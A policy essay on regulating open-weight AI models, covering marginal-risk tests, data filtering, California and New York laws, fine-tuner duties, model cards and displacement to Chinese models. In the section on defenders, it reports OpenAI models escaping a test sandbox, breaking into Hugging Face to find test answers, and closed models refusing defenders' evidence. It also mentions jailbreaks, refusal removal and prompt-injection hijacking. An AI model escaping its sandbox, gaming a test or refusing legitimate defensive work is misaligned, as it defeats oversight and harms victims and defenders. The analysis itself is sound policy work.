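On most of the biology tests, another open model already scored about as well as gpt-oss. That was a reasonable argument for publishing gpt-oss, but each later developer can make the same argument by comparing its model with those already released. Wallace and colleagues warned that a series of releases could reach a dangerous level this way without any single release standing out.

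Suppose that misuse of AI causes an expected €100 million of damage a year, and that the law permits any release that adds no more than €10 million. Ten releases can each add €10 million and pass the test, and together they double the damage to €200 million. In general, if the damage starts at R and each release may add up to d, then after n releases it can be as high as

R + nd

which has no upper limit. Better defences could offset some or all of the increase. But the test would permit the tenth release whether or not they had.

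This objection doesn't really apply to the framework as Kapoor and colleagues wrote it. Steps 2 and 3 cover the risk and the defences that would exist without any open models, so the tenth release would have to be considered together with the previous nine. The paper also allows other comparisons, including one with a closed release. The problem arises when developers compare a model only with the latest open one, because each release then changes the standard for the next.

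Comparing every model with the best closed one has the same weakness, because the closed frontier moves too.

Measuring from a fixed starting point, such as the world of 2024, would show how much risk all the releases have added together. This becomes harder over time because people have to guess what attackers could do today if nobody had published a model since. It can also be unfair to an individual developer. If nine releases have already raised the damage from €100 million to €190 million, withholding the tenth won't undo the increase, because nobody can recall the other nine. The tenth developer is right that its own decision matters little, but the same was true for each of the nine earlier developers.

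Lawmakers can deal with this by asking separately how much risk a release adds and how high the total risk may go. If a developer asks only the first question, a series of releases that each add little risk can together add too much. OpenAI considered both questions for gpt-oss by comparing the model with its rivals and checking it against the High threshold.

So far, government testers have noticed the total risk rising, at least for cyberattacks. They measured the jump from Kimi K3 to Kimi K3.1 Pro and published results for both models. The second set came out a month after the weights, so it could be used to warn defenders but was too late to affect the release.

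### Removing dangerous material from the training data

Users can switch off filters once a model's weights are published, so the most promising safeguard is to keep the model from learning dangerous things by removing the relevant material from its training data. A criminal would then have to teach the model the missing knowledge, which is harder than undoing its refusals.

The results of filtering vary a lot. Casper and colleagues describe recent studies in which filtering greatly reduced a model's knowledge of biological threats. In one, filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing power used to train the model, but it also removed many harmless documents. Filtering seems to work best for removing material on a whole field of science or engineering, and less well for narrow scientific topics or general tendencies such as being rude or answering harmful requests.

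Filtering the training data did little for gpt-oss. OpenAI had removed some hazardous material and cut several biology datasets roughly in half. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI hadn't cut in the same way. After they removed both models' refusals, the two did about equally well on biology. This is a weak test of filtering, because about half of each reduced dataset remained and a model may learn a fact that appears only a few times in its training data.

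Filtering may work less well against hacking than against biological weapons. A model can be a good programmer without knowing how to grow a virus, but finding a flaw in a program takes much the same skills as fixing one. Casper and colleagues list as an open question how far filtering can limit a dangerous ability that is closely tied to a useful one.

Some open models don't refuse to help with hacking. In *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*, Martin (2026) quotes the AI Security Institute as saying that Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of the institute's hacking tasks. The testers didn't have to modify the model or trick it into helping.

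Filtering is only one topic in the survey by Casper and colleagues, who include people from Hugging Face and the AI Security Institute. They identify 16 unsolved problems in five areas: choosing training data, making safeguards harder to remove, testing models after tampering, releasing them in stages, and tracing them after release. Some are quite basic. For example, researchers don't know whether a model can work out dangerous information from the harmless data that passes the filter, or whether filters that work in one language will work in all others. A developer may also not discover that its filtering has failed until the end of a long training run, and might then have to start again.

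The survey describes the state of the research and doesn't measure the amount of harm, but it shows that even a developer that makes a serious effort may be unable to promise that its safeguards will hold.

### An open model on the defenders' side

Open models can also reduce risk. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems, with some of their safeguards relaxed. The models escaped from the test environment through a previously unknown flaw, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for the test answers. ComplexDiscovery reports that Hugging Face used an open Chinese model to help contain the attack. The leading American closed models had refused to process the evidence because they couldn't tell a defender from an attacker.

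Kapoor and colleagues had described the same difficulty two years earlier, when they doubted that developers of closed models could reliably tell well-meant searches for flaws from malicious ones. Safeguards strict enough to stop most attackers will probably stop some defenders as well. Defenders who run an open model on their own machines avoid this problem and can keep confidential evidence to themselves.

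Hugging Face has a commercial interest in open models, and this is a single incident. Closed developers could also give special access to security teams whose identity they have checked, but a company under attack may not have time to apply. Tse and colleagues mention faster response and less dependence on a few suppliers among the benefits of open models for defence.

The attack came from a closed developer's models and an open model helped to stop it, so closed models can't be assumed to be the safe option. A fair estimate of the marginal risk of open models has to subtract the harm of this kind that they prevent, but nobody has a good estimate of that amount.

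### Threats with evidence and threats without

Open models have clearly increased the harm from sexual images of children and of adults who didn't consent. Tests show that open models add a growing risk of cyberattacks, but few real attacks have been traced to them. The evidence on biological weapons suggests that open models added a small risk in 2025, but that evidence is already out of date. There is little evidence that open release adds to the risk from scams, disinformation or loss of control over AI.

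Kapoor and colleagues' other example was fake sexual images, and here, unlike with software flaws, they judged the marginal risk to be considerable. People had used Photoshop to make such images for years, and a bot built on older techniques had produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women. But open image generators made the process much easier for people without technical skills, and let them fine-tune a model to depict a particular person. Developers of closed models can block such requests, while users of open models easily get around the restrictions. Kapoor and colleagues found several real incidents with identifiable victims, and they found the defences weak. Many of these generators run on a phone or a laptop, so preventing people from getting them isn't feasible. It is more realistic to act against models made specifically for this purpose and against the sites that spread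 the images.

Open models have together added a lot of harm, but the next image generator may add almost nothing to what last year's open models already make possible. People who make these images already have tools that work, and will keep them whatever safeguards new models have. A duty on new releases is therefore a poor remedy for the harm that has already happened, though it could still matter if new models produce video or more realistic images.

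The evidence on cyberattacks is strong in the laboratory but weak outside it. Casper and colleagues mention open models fine-tuned specifically for malicious tasks, so some criminals are certainly interested. Lambert, who supports open models, argued in the autumn that GLM-5.3 had been available for more than a month with little public evidence that much had changed. He thought that people who had predicted disaster would be proved wrong, and that even an open release of Anthropic's restricted Mythos model would have sped up existing trends without causing a catastrophe.

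Within weeks, researchers disclosed so many critical software flaws that people began to call the month "Black October". By 30 October Lambert was "nervous" about his view, though he largely stood by it. The disclosures don't show that open models were to blame, and disclosing a flaw so that others can fix it is defensive work. Lambert mentions a suspected theft of billions from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance that month, but thieves regularly robbed such exchanges long before AI could help them.

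However, the lack of known cases is weak evidence, since nobody monitors private copies. Tse and colleagues argue that misuse of the largest open models is mainly a concern with well-resourced attackers, because running and fine-tuning these models takes a lot of computing power and expertise. Kimi K3's weights alone take up about 1.56 terabytes. But Martin reports that each successful attack in the AI Security Institute's tests cost about $42 to run and required no fine-tuning, so a criminal group that can rent suitable hardware may not need to be especially rich. The added cyber risk is therefore real enough to plan for, though nobody can yet say how much damage it has caused.

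Early evidence on biological weapons was mostly reassuring. In 2024 the American telecommunications agency NTIA found that no model, open or closed, helped more with such weapons than the internet did. Kapoor and colleagues cite two studies from the same year with similar findings, and note that information may not be the main obstacle for someone who wants to build a biological weapon.

Closed models have since become more worrying. OpenAI treated its ChatGPT Agent as High risk in biology and chemistry in July 2025. In February 2026, according to Zhang, Anthropic couldn't confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately well-funded state programmes to develop weapons of mass destruction. The best open models lag closed ones by three or four months overall, so they are now probably more capable in general than either of these. Whether they are also more dangerous in biology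 depends on what their developers filtered out and how well the filtering worked. The tests of gpt-oss can't establish this for a model published more than a year later. New tests would be most valuable for this threat, because a single successful attack could kill a great many people.

Open models could plausibly make scams and disinformation worse. Companies that run closed models can mark output as AI-generated, but Tse and colleagues explain that people who run an open model can remove such marks. That makes it harder for platforms to recognise fake text and video. However, email filters catch phishing messages whoever wrote them, and most of the studies Kapoor and colleagues examined hadn't shown that open models add to what existing tools allow. Those studies are from 2023 or earlier, so they are stronger evidence that more research is needed than that open models are safe.

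Tse and colleagues left loss of control out of their framework because they found no substantial evidence that open release makes it more likely. Z.ai, which publishes open models, helped write the framework and benefits from that conclusion. But the conclusion is consistent with the July incident, in which the models that escaped were closed.

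## Which duties can an open developer carry out?

A legal duty can reduce the risk an open release adds only if someone can perform it. A developer who has published a model's weights can still correct the documentation or report an accident, but can't switch off a copy on a stranger's computer. Lawmakers who write duties with closed models in mind may include some whose only effect on open developers is to deter them from publishing.

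### Suitable, necessary and balanced

EU law has a test for whether a rule asks too much of people, known as proportionality. It has three parts:

- The rule must be suitable, meaning that it helps to achieve a legitimate aim.
- It must be necessary, meaning that no less burdensome rule would achieve the aim equally well.
- It must be balanced, meaning that the burden isn't out of proportion to the benefit.

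The Court of Justice applied this test in *Fedesa* (1990) and upheld an EU ban on certain hormones in livestock farming. The Court gives legislators wide discretion in such matters and overturns only manifestly inappropriate measures, so an open developer would probably lose a challenge to the AI Act. The test is more useful to people drafting a duty, including Americans, whose courts don't use it in this form.

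Most of the costs below are rough judgements for a small team with a modest model. The documentation figure is the European Commission's estimate for a high-risk AI system.

| Duty | Can the developer do it after release? | Cost to a small team | What it buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation | Yes | Low with good records, otherwise perhaps €20,000 to €30,000 | Regulators and downstream developers learn the model's limits |
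| Training-data summary | Yes, if it kept records | Low to moderate | Rightsholders and researchers can check the sources |
| Testing before release | No, later tests can only warn people | Low for standard tests, very high for expert tests of dangerous abilities | The developer can hold back a dangerous model |
| Securing weights before release | No, publication ends the duty | Low for basic security, very high against government hackers | Nobody gets the model before the developer has tested it |
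| Incident reporting | Yes, for incidents it hears about | Low | Authorities and other users get a warning |
| Monitoring of use | Only on its own service | High on its own service, impossible for private copies | Early signs of misuse by its own customers |
| Shutdown | Only for copies it runs | Low | Its own service stops, but other copies keep running |
| Liability for modified versions | It can pay, but can't control the changes | Unpredictable, possibly ruinous | Victims get compensation, and the developer takes more care before release |

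An open developer can most easily carry out the duties to provide documentation and a data summary, as long as one public document can serve every reader. It can also carry out a duty to report incidents if that duty begins when the developer learns of an incident. If the duty began when the incident happened, a developer could break the law without knowing that anything had gone wrong.

Testing is suitable because a bad result can still change the decision to publish. Whether it's necessary depends on the model. A regulator would learn almost nothing from a full set of biology tests on a small model that can barely answer school questions. For a model near the frontier, no cheaper duty achieves the same thing. The computing can be cheap, as it was in the AI Security Institute's hacking tests, but it is expensive to find people who can build realistic tests and retrain the model the way an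 attacker would.

Securing the weights before release matters mainly while the developer might still decide not to publish them. If the developer has finished its tests and is about to upload the weights, a theft changes little.

Duties to monitor and shut down a model are suitable only for copies the developer runs itself. If a law extended these duties to copies that other people run, no developer could publish its weights and still comply. Lawmakers may want that result for some models, but then they should defend the rule as a ban on publishing weights and show that the ban is necessary.

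Liability for modified versions is harder to judge because any developer with enough money can pay. Suppose people make 10,000 modified versions of a model, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of causing €10 million of harm. The expected harm is €1 million a year. A small team that had to pay for all of it wouldn't publish, even if other people gained €5 million a year from the model. Now suppose better tests and clearer warnings would have prevented a tenth of the harm. Making the developer liable for that tenth, or €100,000 a year, gives it the same reason to take care as full liability would. Liability for the other €900,000 would compensate victims, but the developer could avoid that harm only by not releasing the model.

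### The shutdown duty in SB 1047

The best-known dispute over a supposedly impossible duty concerned SB 1047, a bill that California's legislature passed in August 2024. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill a month later, mainly because it singled out models by size and cost rather than by how people used them.

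Before training such a model, a developer would have needed the ability to carry out a "full shutdown". In Fortune that August, Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, argued that this meant a kill switch, and that programmers would hesitate to build on a model someone might turn off. She also objected that the bill would hold the original developer liable for other people's misuse, which nobody can fully predict.

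The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) required developers to be able to carry out a full shutdown, which meant stopping the training, the model and its derivatives, but only those "controlled by a developer". It didn't require a kill switch in copies that other people had downloaded to their own servers. Earlier drafts were less clear about this, and the final text didn't define control, so a cautious lawyer might have worried that a licence letting the developer withdraw permission would count as control. But an open developer could have complied by being able to turn off its own machines.

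The criticism about derivatives was more accurate. The duty to report incidents within 72 hours covered only models and derivatives under the developer's control, but two rules that mattered more had no such limit. A developer had to take reasonable care to prevent derivatives from causing or materially enabling a "critical harm", and it couldn't release a model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model or a derivative would do so.

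Critical harms included mass casualties from a chemical or biological weapon, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. The bill applied a form of marginal-risk test by excluding harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get elsewhere. Other covered models didn't count as "elsewhere", so a developer couldn't have excused a release by pointing to a similar covered model that someone had already published. This would have prevented a series of releases, each adding a little risk, from justifying one another.

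Under the bill, a developer's liability would have depended on whether it had taken reasonable care. It wouldn't have been automatically liable for whatever people did with its model, contrary to what some critics suggested. A court would have considered how well the developer investigated the risks and how its precautions compared with those of similar developers. But nobody knows how to make safeguards survive determined fine-tuning. If tests had shown that a model without its safeguards could help cause mass casualties, its developer probably couldn't have published the weights lawfully. For such a model, the bill would have effectively banned open release, and it's easier to defend as a ban than as a list of precautions.

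The definition of a derivative also had a gap. It covered unmodified copies and copies combined with other software. Read literally, though, it covered a fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million and used no more than 3 × 10^25 operations, so a $1,000 fine-tuning run that removed a model's refusals would not have produced a derivative. This was probably a drafting mistake. Even with the gap, developers would have had to explain how they tested for the removal of safeguards. Anyone who spent more than $10 million and used at least 3 × 10^25 operations would have become the developer of a new model, with all of a developer's duties.

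Some duties would also have lasted longer for open models. Developers would have needed an outside audit every year and would have had to send the state a signed statement of compliance for as long as the model remained in public use. The owner of a closed model can end that use by withdrawing the model, but an open model may stay in use for decades.

Small developers had little to fear directly from a bill with a $100 million training-cost threshold, but an earlier draft gave them more reason for concern. According to *SB 1047*, an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, that draft also covered some models below the compute threshold, based on how well they could reasonably be expected to perform. As training became cheaper, such a rule could have reached much smaller organisations.

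### What SB 53 and the RAISE Act ask for instead

California's next attempt, SB 53, dropped SB 1047's shutdown duty and its ban on unreasonably risky releases. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes SB 1047 as a stricter version of SB 53, which has been in force since 1 January 2026. New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025. She signed amendments to it on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the amendments bring the act close to California's law.

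The details of the two laws come from GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), which reproduces the enacted text, and from the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026).

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Vetoed in 2024 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations |
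| Can the law forbid a risky release? | Yes | No | No |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Exemption for open weights | None | None | None |

Both laws define deployment as making a model available for others to use, modify or copy, so publishing weights counts as deployment. Before or at release, the developer must publish a short report that gives the model's release date, languages, intended uses, any restrictions and a way to contact the developer. A model card, the description page that usually accompanies a model, can serve as this report.

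Companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a safety framework that covers how they assess catastrophic risks, use outside evaluators and decide whether to deploy a model. A catastrophic risk is the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion of damage. Their report for each new model must summarise their risk assessments.

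An open developer can carry out all of this. The security duty covers only "unreleased" weights, so it ends when the developer publishes them. The main weakness is that each company writes its own framework. A company that promises little can easily comply, and neither state can stop a release just because the framework is poor. These laws give the public information about dangerous models but don't necessarily prevent their release.

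These rules probably cover few open-weight models so far. Llama 3.1 405B was well below the threshold of 10^26 operations. By the usual formula, Meta's Muse Spark Open, with 42 billion active parameters, would need about 400 trillion training tokens to reach it, though the formula may understate a model's total because reinforcement learning and other later training also count. A developer above the threshold with less than $500 million in revenue has to publish the short report and report incidents, but the fines for not doing so apply only to larger companies.

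New York exempts its accredited colleges and universities when they do academic research. The exemption will help few of them, since hardly any university can afford to train a model with 10^26 operations.

Incident reporting fits open models less well than the other duties. California gives developers 15 days to report an incident after discovering it, and New York gives them 72 hours once they have good reason to believe that one has happened. This protects a developer who doesn't know about an incident involving a stranger's copy, but the authorities may never hear about it. A company hosting the model would be more likely to notice, but Davis Wright Tremaine explains that companies that only use, host, license or build on other people's models don't count as frontier developers under New York's law, so they have no duty to report. Both states let members of the public report incidents,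 so a hosting company could still report one voluntarily.

Hochul's memorandum on the original act, as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), dealt with part of this problem by letting a developer describe the limits of its knowledge when reporting an incident involving a model that an unaffiliated third party had modified. The amended text omits this, but it lets a large developer argue that someone else was responsible for the harm. That helps in court but doesn't clarify what the developer should put in a report.

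### A law that assumed everyone had an account

California's Digital Age Assurance Act of 2025 shows what can happen when lawmakers assume that one company controls a product. It requires the provider of an operating system, such as Windows or iOS, to ask for the user's age during account setup. From 2027, the system must send apps a signal that puts the user in one of four age groups, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1856* (2026).

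Apple and Microsoft can do this fairly easily, but volunteers build many versions of Linux, the open-source operating system, and those versions have no central accounts. Slater (2026) explains in *Supporting Openness & Safety* that these projects might have had to redesign their software, and that the law seemed to make even people who had contributed only a component responsible.

After developers complained, legislators wrote an amendment, AB 1856. Its definition of an operating system provider excludes anyone who distributes an operating system or application under a licence that lets people "copy, redistribute, and modify" it. EFF, a digital-rights group, then dropped its opposition to the bill, although it still dislikes age checks. According to CyberInsider, the two houses passed the amendment in August 2026 by 39 votes to 0 and 69 to 0. It still needed the governor's signature.

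The amendment solved the volunteers' problem but may have made the exemption too broad. Novaknown's *California's ‘Linux Exemption’ May Be Much Bigger Than Linux* (2026) points out that it exempts the distributor, not just the open-source product. Microsoft and Google both publish open-source software, so they could try to claim the exemption for Windows or Android. No court has decided whether that would work. The amendment bases the exemption on the licence, although what mattered was whether the distributor had accounts and could send an age signal.

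Slater wants each duty to match what a person or company knows and controls, but he doesn't conclude that open projects should be exempt from regulation. His principle is a good one for AI too, though the comparison with Linux has limits. If a volunteer's operating system sends no age signal, most children are still using systems that do. But duties on other companies may not make up for the release of a very dangerous open model that nobody has checked.

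### Who controls what

Dries Buytaert, founder of the open-source web-publishing project Drupal, applies the same principle to open-weight models in *Responsibility follows control*. The original developer controls training, testing, documentation and the decision to publish. A repository's operator decides what to display about a model's origin, how to check uploaded files and whether to restrict access. A product builder decides what data and tools the model can reach, and which actions need a person's approval.

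Suppose a company adds an AI agent to its website and the agent tries to delete an article. The agent's permissions determine whether it can, and the website's software can require an editor's approval, keep a record and make the deletion reversible. The company can set up all of these safeguards, but the model's developer can't. A duty to do so therefore suits the company better, and it places no burden on the developer.

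Hosting companies can monitor requests and close accounts, as Narayanan and Kapoor proposed when they called for standards on misuse. SB 1047 went further. It would have required operators of very large computing clusters to identify customers who used enough computing power to train a covered model, and to be able to shut down the machines those customers used to train or run models. The operators could have carried out this shutdown duty, but a criminal renting a few machines to run an open model would have been far below the computing threshold.

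Repositories can't recall a model either, but they can reach many developers at once. If Hugging Face required everyone who uploads a fine-tuned model to name the original and say whether they had changed its safeguards, it could collect information that no single developer has. Some people would lie or upload elsewhere, but the requirement would still help honest users choose a model and would take uploaders very little effort.

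A serious weakness of matching responsibility to control is that a developer gives up control by publishing the weights, and could then claim no responsibility for anything that happens afterwards. But it controlled the decision to publish, and a developer that knows a model is dangerous shouldn't escape responsibility by making itself unable to intervene. Buytaert accepts that, for a catastrophic risk, the release may be the last moment when anyone has meaningful control. His principle therefore supports strict duties before the release of a very capable model and light ones afterwards.

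### Duties for people who modify models

Fine-tuners are the hardest group to deal with because there are many of them and some do real damage. Sophie Williams, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI examine the options in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*. Lawmakers could regulate the people who modify models, require the original developers to guard against dangerous modifications, or rely on guidance and existing law.

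Small modifications to a finished model can greatly improve its performance. The article cites research in which most of the techniques studied raised test scores more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 per cent as much as the original training. A rule based on a modification's share of the original training compute, such as the EU's one-third rule, would miss nearly all such changes.

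Regulating every fine-tuner would be expensive, and much of the work would be repetitive. If 10,000 small companies each spent €2,000 testing whether ordinary fine-tuning weakens a model's safeguards, they would spend €20 million in total. The original developer could test the most common kinds of fine-tuning once, perhaps for €100,000, and publish the results, though it couldn't foresee every modification.

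Williams and her co-authors recommend starting with voluntary guidance for everyone. Lawmakers who regulate original developers should require them to consider how others might modify their models. Many possible precautions, including checking customers' identities and limiting fine-tuning through the developer's service, work only for closed models. An open developer can still test modified versions before release, leave a margin of safety in its assessment and warn people about risky changes.

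The researchers would regulate fine-tuners only if those measures proved insufficient. The rules would then cover only people who fine-tuned a model that the law already covered, and who had either knowingly weakened its safeguards in a significant way or had another reason to believe that the new version might be unacceptably dangerous. They would have to register with the authorities and show either that the modification hadn't raised the risk too far or that other precautions had dealt with the risk.

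Under this test, three people who modify the same powerful model could have quite different duties:

- A lawyer who trains it on contracts has none.
- A hobbyist who deliberately removes its refusals and uploads the result has to register and justify the release.
- A shop owner who unknowingly weakens its safeguards by training it on customer emails has none, unless there was a reason to suspect a problem, such as a warning from the original developer.

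This test is better than one based on compute because it depends on what people did to the model. Criminals wouldn't register, but a regulator could act against people who openly publish dangerous versions. The test could burden researchers who study a model by removing its refusals, as OpenAI did before releasing gpt-oss. Lawmakers could avoid much of this burden by applying the duties only to people who publish the modified model or offer it to others.

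The researchers found few cases in which a modification had verifiably caused harm, partly because it's hard to prove that the modification was responsible. That supports their advice to gather evidence first. Their proposal also has a loophole that needs closing in the meantime. If the law prohibited original developers, but not fine-tuners, from training on certain dangerous data, a company could set up a subsidiary to do that training afterwards.

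### What model cards tell people

A fine-tuner can act on a warning only if the original developer gives one. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the documentation of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026:

- 498 had a model card.
- 425 stated a licence.
- 376 had fields specifically about safety.
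- 106 had an acceptable use policy, which lists what people may not do with the model.

Nearly every developer already writes a model card, so requiring one would add little work and little information. But many developers warn in the card that a model "may generate harmful content" without explaining what they tested, how the model failed or what would make it less safe. They also rarely say whether they trained the model on another model's outputs, which could have passed on that model's faults.

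Popular models didn't have better documentation. The number of downloads explained less than 1 per cent of the variation in how often a model card used words related to safety and governance. The developer mattered more, with Meta and Google using such words more often than Alibaba's Qwen team. Counting words is a crude measure, since a long list of vague warnings scores higher than one precise test result. But the lack of a link with downloads suggests that demand from users won't improve the cards without outside pressure.

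Use policies have legal problems too. About 61 per cent of the models had permissive open-source licences such as Apache 2.0, which give everyone broad rights to use the models. A separate policy that forbids certain uses may conflict with those rights, and users may never have agreed to it. For example, Alibaba has published a usage policy for Qwen, but the model cards don't mention it. Even when a policy is legally sound, an open developer usually can't tell who is breaking it.

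Chae and colleagues propose a standard safety card that describes a model's origins, its safety training and the results of realistic misuse tests. They also propose writing the use policy into the licence. The card is the more promising proposal because it helps honest people whether or not a court would enforce the policy.

The paper also considers the objection that compulsory disclosures cost money and often fail, as with privacy notices that hardly anyone reads. It replies that people who build on models are more expert than ordinary consumers. That is true of many of them, but not of a shop owner who uses an automatic fine-tuning tool. A short warning about which changes weaken the safeguards would probably help such users more than a long form, and would cost a small developer much less. The warning also has to reach people who build on a modified version, because safety information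 often gets lost when someone adapts a model and uploads it with a new model card.

### Requiring permission to publish

The strictest duty is to get a government's permission before releasing the weights. Buytaert would let a government block a release only if there were clear evidence that the release would make catastrophic harm much easier than existing models and tools already do, and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. He would also require that rules for products and users couldn't prevent the harm in time. These conditions closely match the proportionality test, under which a ban must be suitable (his second condition) and necessary (his third). As of July 2026, he had seen no public evidence that any open-weight model was dangerous enough to block, though he expected that one would be. His standard of proof may be too high for a risk that tests can only estimate,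 since clear evidence might arrive only after the harm.

Requiring a licence to publish weights also raises a free-speech objection in the United States. Weights are information, and the First Amendment makes it very difficult for a government to demand approval before someone publishes information. In *Bernstein* (1999), a federal appeals court treated encryption source code as speech, although it later withdrew the opinion. The counterargument is that programmers read source code to learn from it, while almost nobody reads weights, so restricting them may regulate what a machine can do rather than what a person wants to express. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech and recommends that any licensing system include First Amendment protections regardless. For instance, lawmakers could set short deadlines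 for the regulator and guarantee a quick decision by a judge, as the Supreme Court required for film censorship in 1965. Duties to test or document a model are easier to defend because the developer remains free to publish, though forcing a company to disclose information can also raise First Amendment questions.

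## Can national rules work when weights cross borders?

A government can enforce a duty only against people and companies it can reach, but anyone can download a model that a company abroad has published. Opponents of strict national rules therefore argue that if one country burdens its developers of open models, users will turn to models from elsewhere, and the country will lose both its industry and the safeguards it wanted.

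### Where users would go

Just Security, an American website on national security law, published an article that used a version of this argument to defend American open models. Most governments, universities and start-ups will need to build on someone else's open models, according to the article. If the United States shut down open development at home, China would probably keep advancing and more of the world would build on Chinese models.

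Users would have plenty to choose from. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, notes that the strongest open-weight models since 2025 have come from Chinese labs. In *Two Loops*, Luong (2026) reports more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen on Hugging Face and describes a loop in which wide use leads to improvements that attract more users.

Safety could suffer too, though only if a fairly large share of users moved. Suppose that a country's open models cause 10 serious incidents a year, and that new duties would cut this to 6 if every developer complied. Some developers withdraw their models instead. Of their users, 80 per cent switch to foreign models, which would cause 15 incidents a year if everyone used them, and the rest give up on open models. If w is the share of use that the withdrawn models accounted for, the expected number of incidents is

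6(1 − w) + 0.8 × 15w = 6 + 6w

This is lower than 10 as long as w is below two-thirds. If full compliance with weaker duties cut incidents only to 9, w would have to be below one-third. Displacement is therefore a better objection to duties that achieve little than to a test that prevents serious harm. The calculation leaves out the benefits users lose and assumes that the country's rules don't reach foreign models at all.

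Kazeeva (2026) makes a European version of the argument in *Perspectives for Open Source AI*, concluding that the AI Act discourages people from contributing to open-source projects based in Europe. She bases this on a reading of the law and doesn't count projects. Moving to Shenzhen wouldn't exempt a developer from the Act, because it covers anyone who offers a model in the EU. But a Chinese developer can exclude the EU and keep most of its users, which is much harder for a European developer.

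How long the damage would last depends on how easily users could switch back. In *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, Sharma (2026) compares Chinese models with the network equipment Huawei sold worldwide. Congress first set aside $1.9 billion to remove Chinese equipment from rural American networks, and approved costs later rose to $4.98 billion. Models are easier to replace, and a ministry that can retrain on an American model within months isn't yet dependent on anyone. Sharma expects dependence to grow if engineers, tools and fine-tuned versions accumulate around Chinese models, because users would then need the next Chinese release.

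### Kimi K3 and the distillation dispute

The Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish its weights by 27 July. The model had 2.8 trillion parameters. One widely used index ranked it fourth in the world, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

Within days, the Trump administration was again considering a ban on Chinese models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models*. On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, accused Moonshot of covertly distilling K3 from the outputs of Anthropic's Fable on an industrial scale. He also alleged that Moonshot had used export-restricted Nvidia chips in Thailand. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the same day that sanctions were "on the table" for Chinese companies whose distillation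 amounted to theft.

A Moonshot executive had already denied distillation and credited the company's own architecture. ComplexDiscovery reports that several AI researchers also doubted the accusation, because Fable 5 had been public only briefly before Moonshot finished K3. The dispute matters for displacement because, if Kratsios is right, some of the foreign competition depends on access to American closed models, and their owners could slow it by guarding that access better. Guarding access would not have that effect if Moonshot built K3 without distillation.

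On 22 July, two days before the larger companies' open letter, nearly 200 start-ups wrote to President Trump and other officials to oppose a ban on Chinese weights. They argued that it would raise small companies' costs and entrench a few dominant American suppliers. These start-ups save money by using cheap models, so their letter is good evidence of what customers want but provides little evidence about security. If the government banned Chinese models and also burdened American open developers, small companies would have few open models left to use.

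Moonshot published the weights on 27 July, five days after Bessent's threat. Any later sanctions could hurt the company but couldn't recall the published weights.

### The American review and its exemption

The administration had asked much less of American developers. In Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June, Trump told the Treasury, the National Security Agency and two other agencies to create classified tests for deciding which models are "covered frontier models", a term the order left them to define. Developers can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before release. The order expressly doesn't authorise compulsory licensing or approval of models.

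In August the administration reportedly exempted American open-weight models from the resulting guidelines. Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, adds that the White House had no plans to publish the framework. Outsiders therefore can't easily tell whether the exemption has since changed.

An exemption from a voluntary review gives developers very little, since they could decline to take part anyway. The government gives up more, because it may lose its last chance to test an open model before release. MacCarthy opposes the exemption but also thinks that banning open models would be a terrible idea.

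Congress may replace the voluntary system with a compulsory one, such as the one in the MONITOR Act. Democrats won November's midterm elections amid a backlash against the technology industry. This probably improves the chances of binding rules, though Trump would still have to sign them.

### How safe are the substitutes?

The US government's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has compared DeepSeek's models with American ones. When testers used jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting past a model's safeguards, a DeepSeek model answered 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, while the American models answered 8 per cent. TechRepublic's *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls* (2026) reports these figures and says they apply only to the versions tested.

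DeepSeek's models were also easier to hijack, according to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* (2026). An attacker hijacks a model by hiding instructions in something it reads, such as an email, so that it follows those instructions instead of its user's.

These results suggest that displacement would mainly endanger honest users. If a bank moved its AI agents from an American open model to the DeepSeek model, outsiders could hijack the agents more easily. A criminal would gain much less from the bank's move, because criminals can already download both models, and OpenAI's researchers easily removed almost all refusals from gpt-oss. The 94 and 8 per cent figures therefore overstate how much displacement would help people who intend harm.

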